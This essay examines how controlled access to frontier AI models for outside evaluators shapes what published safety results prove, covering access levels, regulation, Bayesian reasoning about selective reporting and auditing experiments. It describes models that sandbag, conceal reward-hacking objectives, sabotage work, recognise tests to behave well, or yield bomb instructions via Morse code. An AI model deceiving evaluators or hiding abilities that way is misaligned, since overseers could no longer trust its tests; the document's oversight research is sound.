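# How to tell whether controlled access to AI models for research and evaluation is working

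## What controlled access is and what it is meant to achieve

Controlled access is an arrangement in which only approved people may study an AI model, on terms that its developer or a public body sets. An access regime is the set of rules for one such arrangement: who gets access, what they may see and what they may publish. Most leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wanted to run a copy would need them. Scientists, government testers and auditors who want to know whether such a model is dangerous therefore need the company's permission for nearly everything beyond ordinary use. Developers defend this restriction as a safety measure, but it also gives them control over much of the evidence about their own products, so it matters whether outsiders could tell if the arrangement stopped working.

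Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 shows the usual scale of controlled access. Two outside teams tested the model beforehand: Apollo Research, which looks for models pursuing hidden aims, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had less than a week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a classification of testing practice. A team in that position can usually send the model prompts and read its replies, and sometimes also the reasoning it wrote while producing them. It usually cannot examine the model's internal workings, and it often has to rely on what the company says about training and its own tests. Apollo found low rates of deception in Sonnet 4.5 but raised the concern that the model had recognised it was being tested. A week leaves little time to build a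 new test that would resolve such a concern.

The developer makes most of the decisions about controlled access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. In a case from August 2026, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, after OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI, as recorded in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so their account does not cover that question.

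### Who gets in

Embedded assessment is the most closed form of access. An outside evaluator works inside a developer's offices and systems under an agreement, much as METR's three investigators did during their six days at OpenAI, so a few people see a great deal. Government testing before release is a little wider. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI. Its American counterpart works through voluntary agreements with developers. In a restricted release, the developer gives a finished model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Those users may want to use the model rather than study it.

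Research programmes that give access through an API can take in more people. An API lets a researcher's program query a model that stays on the developer's servers. Academics and independent researchers apply, and the developer chooses among them.

The last option is to publish the weights so that anyone can download them. Strictly speaking, this isn't controlled access, but it is the obvious comparison for the other options. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, put the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. They also point out that nobody can undo such a release and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

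This ordering reflects how many people get access, not how much they can see. An embedded assessor may read internal documents that no API user will ever know about. Published weights give many people deep access to the model, but the developer may still withhold the training data and its own test results.

### How much they see

Evaluators use three terms for depth of access. Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as the raw reasoning it writes before an answer or the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's weights and its internal activity, which is the signals that pass through the model as it computes. The definitions vary slightly between authors. Charnock and colleagues, for example, count raw reasoning as part of black-box access.

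The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has about a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities and knows which answer to look for can calculate how likely it is without having to sample it. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that may bring out an ability hidden by the model's safety training. With white-box access, evaluators can alter the model's internal signals or train small detectors on them. Researchers have used these methods on models with published weights to find harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

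Charnock and colleagues combine model access with information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, try versions without safety training, switch safety filters off | Standing instructions to the model, topics kept out of the training data, how well the safety filters perform, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
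| AL2 | Fine-tune it on any data, change how it picks its words, read probabilities, see how the filters respond | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Read and alter its internal activity, fine-tune it towards an objective of their own, examine the filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

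They consider AL1 enough only for basic assurance, and AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. The week for Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1 only because it was too short. They worked from public information, so some companies may have granted more access than the classification shows.

The middle columns depend on each other. A model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following the developer's standing instructions not to answer, and an evaluator who can read those instructions can better tell which. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond the model itself, by reading governance records and interviewing staff, because a company can do harm through poor security or through a model it uses only internally. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit supports, not how much access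 the auditor had. Level one is the best current practice. Auditors at level four could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level three or four.

### Why developers restrict access, and what they owe in return

The risk of misuse is the reason for restricting access that developers can most easily defend in public. An evaluator with a version of the model that refuses nothing could use it to plan a cyberattack, and notes on how to get past a safety filter would help any criminal who obtained them. Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Trade secrets can also leak through a model's outputs. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and architecture. Staff also have to spend time setting up accounts, answering questions and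 monitoring security for every outside team.

Hurel and colleagues set out the security side in detail. They list seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists after the work is over

They then cross these with six types of access, from plain queries to the computing infrastructure, and give the risks indicative severity ratings. The material came from 39 experts, through three workshops and further consultations, and Google supported the project. It is informed judgement about what could go wrong, not a record of how often it has. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by evaluators is unlikely, and expect that measures already used in other industries, such as accounts that expire and on-site reading rooms, would deal with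 most of the danger.

The four reasons are not equally important. Misuse and stolen weights threaten the public. Losing trade secrets and staff time hurts the company, but it could accept those losses in exchange for better evidence without putting anyone else at risk. A restriction that a developer justifies on safety grounds may in practice serve the company's convenience, and outsiders who see only the rule cannot easily tell.

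A controlled access regime has to provide protection and reliable knowledge in return for its restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives outside assessment three purposes: confirmation, which means checking the developer's own tests, sometimes by rerunning them; robustness, which means testing the same safety claims by other methods; and supplementation, which means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. Only the first two test the developer's claims, so a company could employ many outside experts for supplementation and still leave the public with no independent check on those claims. The Forum also recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary", and under a custom contract the company has a large say in what counts as necessary.

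### What the law now requires

The Commission published the final version of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. Those obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, and SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The Code's safety chapter concerns only what the European Commission calls a "small number" of providers, which its drafters assumed to be 5 to 15.

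The English text of the Code is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before releasing a model, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it, and must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most cases. Signatories are exempt if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already passed assessment, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, publish the criteria for choosing them, and not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. The Code does not define "adequate", so much depends on how the word is interpreted.

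Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an audit every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the auditor may have no financial interest in the outcome and must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions. The state may see less than the auditor, as DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The audits test compliance, so an auditor can establish that a company did what the law and its own policies required and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

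### Two ways to fail, and four tests

An access regime fails to protect when somebody steals the weights or an attacker gets an evaluator's notes. It fails to inform when evaluators see too little, when the people best placed to find a problem never get access, or when results are never shared. A leak usually leaves evidence, though a careful thief may go unnoticed. A failure to inform may leave no trace, because a model whose dangers nobody found looks the same from outside as a model without any.

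A regime can also do well at one task and contribute little to the other. In the summer of 2026, AVERI, an auditing research institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The protection worked largely as planned, although some of the code could not be inspected. MINT Lab reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and that no safety score was published. This was not improper, since the partners were trying out a method, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model was.

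Four tests can reveal a failure to inform. Each needs a count and a total to divide it by, because a count alone can make access look better than it is. For example, admitting 50 researchers means accepting only 1% of applicants if 5,000 applied.

Replication means other people repeating a test, on the same model or with a new method, to see whether the finding holds. The relevant measure is the share of findings published under the access regime that someone outside the original team has tested again. An attempt counts whether or not the finding holds, because the aim is to learn whether the regime lets other people test it. Exact repeats are hard even when both sides cooperate because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure.

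The inclusion test compares the number of applications from unaffiliated researchers that the developer accepted with the total number those researchers submitted. Unaffiliated researchers have no employment, contract, funding or standing partnership with the developer whose model they study. The measure cannot be used where admission is by invitation, because there are no applications to count, and it misses people who never applied because they expected a refusal. The Code's rule on access after release requires companies to publish their selection criteria but not these two application numbers.

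The third test is whether null results are published. A null result comes from a completed study that did not find the effect or danger it looked for, while an inconclusive result comes from a study that could not answer its question, for example because access or time ran out. Developers often welcome null results in safety testing, whereas in most sciences such results disappoint whoever paid for the study. The results at risk of suppression in safety testing are the unfavourable ones, so the measure should be the share of all null and unfavourable results that are published. Calculating that share requires a list of studies drawn up before the results came in. The same list would show how many studies were inconclusive, which readers could otherwise mistake for evidence of safety.

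The last test compares the regime with a feasible alternative that admits more people or shows them more. When both arrangements cover the same model, the measure is the number of dangers evaluators found under the existing rules, out of all those found under either arrangement. If they found 6 of 10, the restrictions made them miss 4. The comparison also needs a measure of harm, such as security incidents per evaluator admitted under each arrangement, because the alternative is better only if evaluators learn more from it at no greater risk. For the most capable models, published weights are a poor substitute for that alternative because they bring dangers that a larger API programme, or another three weeks of testing, would not.

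## Theory: how permission changes what a published result proves

When evaluators need a developer's permission to test a model, the terms of that permission can weaken the test. They can also let the developer choose which of the evaluators' reports the public sees. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows how much each of these effects weakens a published result as evidence.

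The rule starts with how likely a claim seemed before the evidence came in. It then compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the claim as likely as it was before.

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones would flag 120 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. It would pass the other 80 dangerous models and 760 safe ones. Of the 840 models with a favourable result, 80 (about 9.5%) would be dangerous. Of the 160 with an unfavourable result, 120 (75%) would be dangerous.

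A reader can therefore lower the 20% to 9.5% after a favourable report, provided one team announced one test in advance and would have published whatever it found. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of dangerous models, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the terms of access.

### When the developer picks the report

Suppose instead that four teams test the model independently, and the developer releases one favourable report if it has one. All four teams catch a dangerous model only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so the developer of a dangerous model has a favourable report to release 87% of the time. The developer of a safe model almost always has one. Because the report would probably have appeared either way, it lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17.9%. With ten teams, that probability falls only to 19.9%.

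Everything in the released report can be true. But the reader sees the same report whether the other three teams also found nothing, in which case the chance of danger is about 0.8%, or all three found danger, in which case it is over 99%.

Suppression does less damage when there is only one test and everyone knows about it. Say the developer publishes 95% of favourable reports and 40% of unfavourable ones. A favourable report still leaves a 9.5% probability that the model is dangerous, because the developer withholds 5% of favourable reports whether the model is dangerous or safe. Suppression does change what readers can infer when no report appears.

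### Silence, and the case for a register

At those publication rates, the developer withholds 76 reports on dangerous models (4 of the 80 favourable ones and 72 of the 120 unfavourable ones) and 62 on safe models (38 favourable reports and 24 false alarms). Dangerous models therefore account for 76 of the 138 unreported tests. A reader who knows that a test took place but sees no report should raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 55%.

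Only someone who knows about the test can draw that inference. If evaluators test one model in ten and outsiders can't tell which, hearing nothing about a particular model raises the 20% to just 20.5%. This is the main argument for a public register in which evaluators enter each test before they have results. An entry would need the model version, the research question, the dates and the level of access, but could leave out the test questions. Other sciences call a plan filed in advance a pre-registration. María Victoria Carro and colleagues have drafted a pre-registration protocol for AI, PREP-eval, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites as a manuscript under review.

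Even with a register, a missing result would not always be suspicious. Suppose a quarter of all tests end without an answer because time or access ran out, and that this happens equally often with safe and dangerous models. A missing result then raises the probability that a model is dangerous to only about 30%, so evaluators should also record in the register when a test was inconclusive. A register can't list tests that the developer never allowed, and a developer that expects readers to draw conclusions from missing results might permit fewer tests.

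Silence also carries no information if the developer withholds every report, good or bad. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider a case where the public learns only that an independent review took place. They grant that this gives limited assurance, but say it tells outsiders nothing about what the evaluators found. That is correct when every report is withheld, since the chance of danger stays at 20%, but not when the developer is known to publish good news more readily than bad. Applying the calculation to a real company would require measured publication bias in place of the 95% and 40%.

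### A null result is worth no more than the test behind it

When a single test's result is always published, the strength of a favourable result as evidence depends on how well the test detects danger. With everything else held fixed, a favourable result lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 17.4% if the test detects danger 20% of the time, and to about 2.6% if it detects danger 90% of the time. If it detects danger only 5% of the time, it flags dangerous models no more often than safe ones, so a favourable result leaves the probability at 20%.

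Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what this means for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers at some unacceptable rate with one that does so half as often, and asks how far a run with no harmful answers favours the second. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Starting from the same 20% chance of danger, Kaur's formula gives these results for a clean run of that size:

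| Harmful answers from the dangerous model | Harmful answers from the acceptable model | Chance of danger after 520 clean answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 16.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 19.6% |

A small benchmark provides a lot of evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Adding prompts helps only up to a point, since even 100,000 clean answers can't halve the odds of danger if the harmful rate is below about 14 in a million. For rare harms, an unfavourable finding is also much more informative than a favourable one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a single harmful answer among the 520 carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. A developer able to withhold that one answer could remove most of the information the test would provide.

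The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes a recent system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. No number of tests using ordinary requests would have found it.

Permission affects the detection rate because it determines what evaluators can try. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that when evaluators fail to draw out a dangerous ability, their failure is better evidence that users will fail too if the evaluators had deeper access than users will get. The post suggests giving evaluators a version of the model without safety filters or refusal training and, ideally, permission to fine-tune it.

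Deeper access does not automatically produce better evidence. Kaur shows that a test's value depends on the gap between how often it flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a single null result from a method that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones cuts the odds of danger ninefold. A benchmark aimed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. If a method flags 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of safe ones, five null results from it lower the odds less than one from the first method. An evaluator who can retrain a model freely may get something harmful out of nearly any model. That matters a great deal if the worry is theft of the weights, since a thief could do the same, and much less if the worry is what ordinary users can do, so the depth of access has to suit the danger in question.

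### When every team misses the same thing

These results assume that readers know how many teams tested the model, how often the developer publishes each kind of result, and how good the test is. The quality of the test can be hard to know. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* describes current evaluation frameworks for agentic systems, which take actions through software tools, as lacking agreed standards of scientific validity, so an evaluator may be unable to give a reliable detection rate.

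The most important assumption is that each team's chance of catching a dangerous model is independent of the others'. Four favourable reports lowered the probability that the model is dangerous to 0.8% only because of this independence. Suppose that a third of dangerous models recognise any test and behave well during it, while each team has a 90% chance of catching any of the rest. Each test still detects 60% of dangerous models overall, but four favourable reports now leave the probability of danger at about 9.3%, barely below the 9.5% after one.

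Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of both deception and recognising a test could appear benign during evaluation and behave differently once deployed. Kaur derives the same problem mathematically. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every team sees only the behaviour that strategy produces, and no number of tests can yield more information than that behaviour reveals.

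The terms of access can create the same dependence even when the model is not deceptive. Four teams that use the same API for the same week and rely on the same statements from the developer are likely to miss the same things. This is a reason to vary what evaluators may see, since admitting more teams on identical terms would not fix the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them report where their conclusions differ. Such differences would give readers some idea of how independent the teams were.

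### Access is not evidence

In September 2026 the leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 24 September 2026) states the obvious objection in its title and discusses how to make sure that the results are useful.

Bayes' rule supports the headline claim, with one exception. Granting access would itself be evidence of safety if developers of dangerous models were less willing to grant it. If they agreed 60% of the time and developers of safe models agreed 90% of the time, agreement alone would lower the 20% chance that a model is dangerous to about 14%. But when most of the leading companies promise access in the same month, the promise does little to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. If pressure from the public or a regulator leads every company to agree, agreement is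 no longer evidence of safety.

A test is evidence about a danger only if it can detect that danger. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what somebody tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. The same mismatch can occur however good the access is. For example, an evaluator who spends a month inside a company studying its cybersecurity learns little about whether its model deceives people.

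Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and publicly try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo welcomes embedded evaluation but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Only access and resources affect what a result proves, because the public can still learn from excellent evidence that a developer ignores, if the evaluators publish it.

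Access still matters because it limits how good a test can be, so readers need to know what access evaluators had in order to judge a null result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise argues for disclosing the access evaluators received and the limitations they met. According to GovAI's summary, it recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A fixed schedule makes a missing report easy to notice, so it partly serves the purpose of a register, though the paper's abstract does not mention this advantage.

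### Why evaluators need privacy too

Telling the developer everything about a test can ruin it. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that most work on secure access protects only the developer. They define a privacy problem as one side requiring information that the other wants to keep private, and call it mutual when this holds in both directions. The evaluator needs to know about the model's training and internal workings, which the developer guards. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, but getting it may involve watching the evaluator work, which would expose the test questions.

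If test questions leak into training data, a model can pass without having the quality the test was meant to measure. A developer that knows the scoring method can also raise the score without improving that quality. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

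In the worked example, a leak that cut the detection rate from 60% to 20% would leave the probability of danger at 17.4% after a favourable result. A reader who didn't know about the leak would still put it at 9.5%.

Bucknall and colleagues show that evaluators take the risk of leaks seriously, though they don't estimate how often leaks happen. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's API. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify this. Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, since a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away from a voluntary agreement. A badly drafted legal requirement could shift the power to evaluators and put the model's security at risk.

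They suggest cryptographic proofs, secure hardware, or a neutral intermediary that can see both sides' secrets. The cryptographic work that they found protected only the developer, and an early trial of secure hardware revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. AVERI's 2026 secure-enclave test with Google shows that protecting both sides is now practical for at least some tests.

One objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators who shared their methods. After an audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give evaluators more access and information without seeing the test. They accept that evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but think the independence may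 justify this. Their reply is persuasive for fixed sets of questions, which a leak can spoil completely, but weaker for open-ended investigation, where an engineer's advice may raise the detection rate by more than the loss of secrecy lowers it.

A second objection, which is harder to meet, is that outsiders can't check the quality of a test they aren't allowed to see. Bucknall and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators, or allowing more openness where the subject is less sensitive. Accreditation may show that a team is competent, but anyone else still needs the questions to repeat the test.

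### Dangerous findings and return invitations

Some details of a test could help criminals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, advises against releasing exact prompts and reusable attack templates, because this makes misuse easier and makes it harder to establish that a developer did not train on them. It recommends publishing aggregate results and giving the detailed evidence to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. The Singapore Consensus also warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

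This is a good reason to withhold a method, but a much weaker one to withhold a result. In the worked example, readers needed to know whether the test found danger, how good the test was and how many others took place, but they didn't need a working attack. Still, just knowing that a model can do something may help attackers decide where to look, and a delay while the developer fixes the problem might be justified. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* proposes that the US government's testing centre publish a tier of evaluations alongside its classified ones, which would make some results public without exposing the rest.

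Dangerous findings are mostly unfavourable to the developer, so even if it withholds them honestly, readers cannot tell from the publication record whether it was protecting the public or its share price. They could tell only if someone without a stake in the company reviewed what it removed.

The case for restriction also relies on evaluators' concern for their reputations. Evaluators want to be invited back, which might tempt them to go easy on a developer, but an evaluator caught missing an obvious danger would lose credibility. If that risk is a strong enough check, the developer's power to choose its evaluators does little harm.

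In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, is not enough. Bak-Coleman says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation. In an invented example, an evaluator receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation and worries that he will lose both the job and the next invitation unless his report is glowing. The example shows how the standard could fail, but it is not evidence that any evaluator has behaved this way. A comment under the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* mentions evaluators worrying about losing API access if they speak out, but this is second-hand.

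Suppose the hope of being given access again led evaluators to report half of their unfavourable results as favourable. After a favourable report, the probability of danger would then be about 15% instead of 9.5%. After an unfavourable report it would still be 75%, because the evaluators who reported unfavourable results would have the same grounds as before. This kind of pressure therefore makes favourable reports less credible without affecting the credibility of unfavourable ones. Experiments on auditors' incentives can help show whether half is a realistic estimate.

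Reputation can restrain evaluators only if somebody later discovers what they missed and can trace it to them. That requires a record of who tested what, and other people with enough access to find the error. Under a restrictive access regime both may be missing, so reputation becomes a weaker safeguard as the developer's control increases. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control and forbids payment that depends on the findings. These terms address direct pressure, but the developer can still invite someone else next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that an auditor who wrote a critical report would not lose the next job. However, companies would choose whether to pay the fees that fund it, and a developer that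 preferred to choose its own evaluators might stay out.

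## Experiments that vary evaluators' access or independence

Experiments can measure how often a test detects a problem and how honestly evaluators report the results. Researchers can plant a problem in a model, give teams different access to the model and record which teams find the problem. They can also change who chooses and pays an auditor, then check the auditor's reports against a second measurement. Experiments on access to AI models have become more common since 2025, but the best evidence on independence comes from factory audits in India.

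### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its training process instead of doing what its developers wanted, a fault called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the team that failed had only API access, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded.

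Only the API team failed, but four teams are too few to show that deeper access made the difference. If access had no effect and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The teams may also have differed in skill. Because the deeper access combined weights with training data, the comparison can't show which of the two a developer would need to share.

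The same people couldn't repeat the audit because they already knew the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which could start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internal activity, but it used this access well enough to find the objective in only 13% of runs under realistic conditions.

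### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging means doing badly on a test to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside partners. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and three or four evaluators had to work out which ones did. The evaluators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are small detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that they assigned to each model.

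| Model | Did it sandbag? | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas coin flips would have got two or three right. After the first phase, they were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. Two of the honest models looked suspicious because of harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning.

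Fine-tuning was the most useful kind of access. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The evaluators ran out of time before trying this on the task where Oak sandbagged, but later analysis suggests that they would have caught the sandbagging if they had. The same training also improved some honest models, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for proving it. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised several false alarms, and the evaluators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Reading answers and varying prompts worked worst.

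The design doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The same people worked on both phases in the same order, and there was no comparison team that got the extra 80 hours but wasn't allowed to fine-tune. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and ten models, five of them from a trial run, can't yield reliable detection rates. They also directly trained the models to sandbag, which resembles what a dishonest developer might do more than a fault that arises by accident.

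Including honest models still improved on the hidden-objective audit, because it revealed false alarms. In the first phase, the evaluators flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three honest ones, so a flag was not evidence of danger.

### What later experiments found

Anthropic ran a similar contest to test its own release checks. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to evade detection, and added two benign versions. An automated agent generated thousands of test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

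The agent's summaries and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman found clear evidence against the other two by reading the individual conversations with the most worrying scores. The experiment did not vary access, but it does show that an outsider who relied on a summary would have missed the other two. Evaluators at Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level might have to rely on one.

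AuditBench is the largest comparison of auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses after each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6% and 58%. They used a second AI model to write varied prompts, including some that made the target continue a text or finish an answer that the investigator had begun.

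White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most effectively against confessing. One tool, which altered a model's internal signals to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

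Sheshadri and colleagues compared individual tools rather than levels of access, because the investigator had chat and only one extra tool at a time. Their results therefore don't show that white-box access is worthless. An evaluator with white-box access could use the black-box tools too, and a more capable investigator might make better use of noisy internal signals. The tools that performed best also require more than ordinary chat access, because a developer has to let evaluators control how a reply begins or remove the usual chat format.

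A tool's value can also depend on the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), AI auditors searched for biases planted in medical models. All three white-box methods helped them find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. Black-box auditing worked better on models that put the bias into words more often.

Goyal and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of access. They varied access separately from the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detector, and ran each combination 64 times on three simulated tasks. For the last two tasks in the table, the score is the chance that the detector rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

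| Task | Models | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with a large enough detector |
| Detect a developer passing off the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 | Helped up to about 100 queries, but only with access beyond the bare prediction |
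| Detect lies | 4 large language models | First internal layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it |

For group differences, little would be lost if a developer refused internal access and offered more queries instead. That wouldn't work for manipulated responses, because predictions alone never raised the score above guessing, however many were used. Lie detection falls between the two. A detector trained on 3,000 replies without internal access scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 replies with a single internal layer scored 0.92. Combining the 3,000 replies with the internal layer raised the score to 0.98.

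Those lie-detection scores come from testing detectors on the same kinds of lies they were trained on. With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on familiar lies but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, detectors with more internal access did worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the training examples. A developer could truthfully report that outsiders had white-box access and a detector that scored 0.99, but the detector might still miss most of the lies that matter.

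The simulations didn't cover fine-tuning or access to training data, and unlike real auditors, Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers in advance. Another weakness of auditing games is that researchers plant the problem through narrow training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

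### The argument for white-box access

The best-known argument for deeper access, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), came before any of these experiments. At the time, outsiders tested the leading models almost entirely through their inputs and outputs. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

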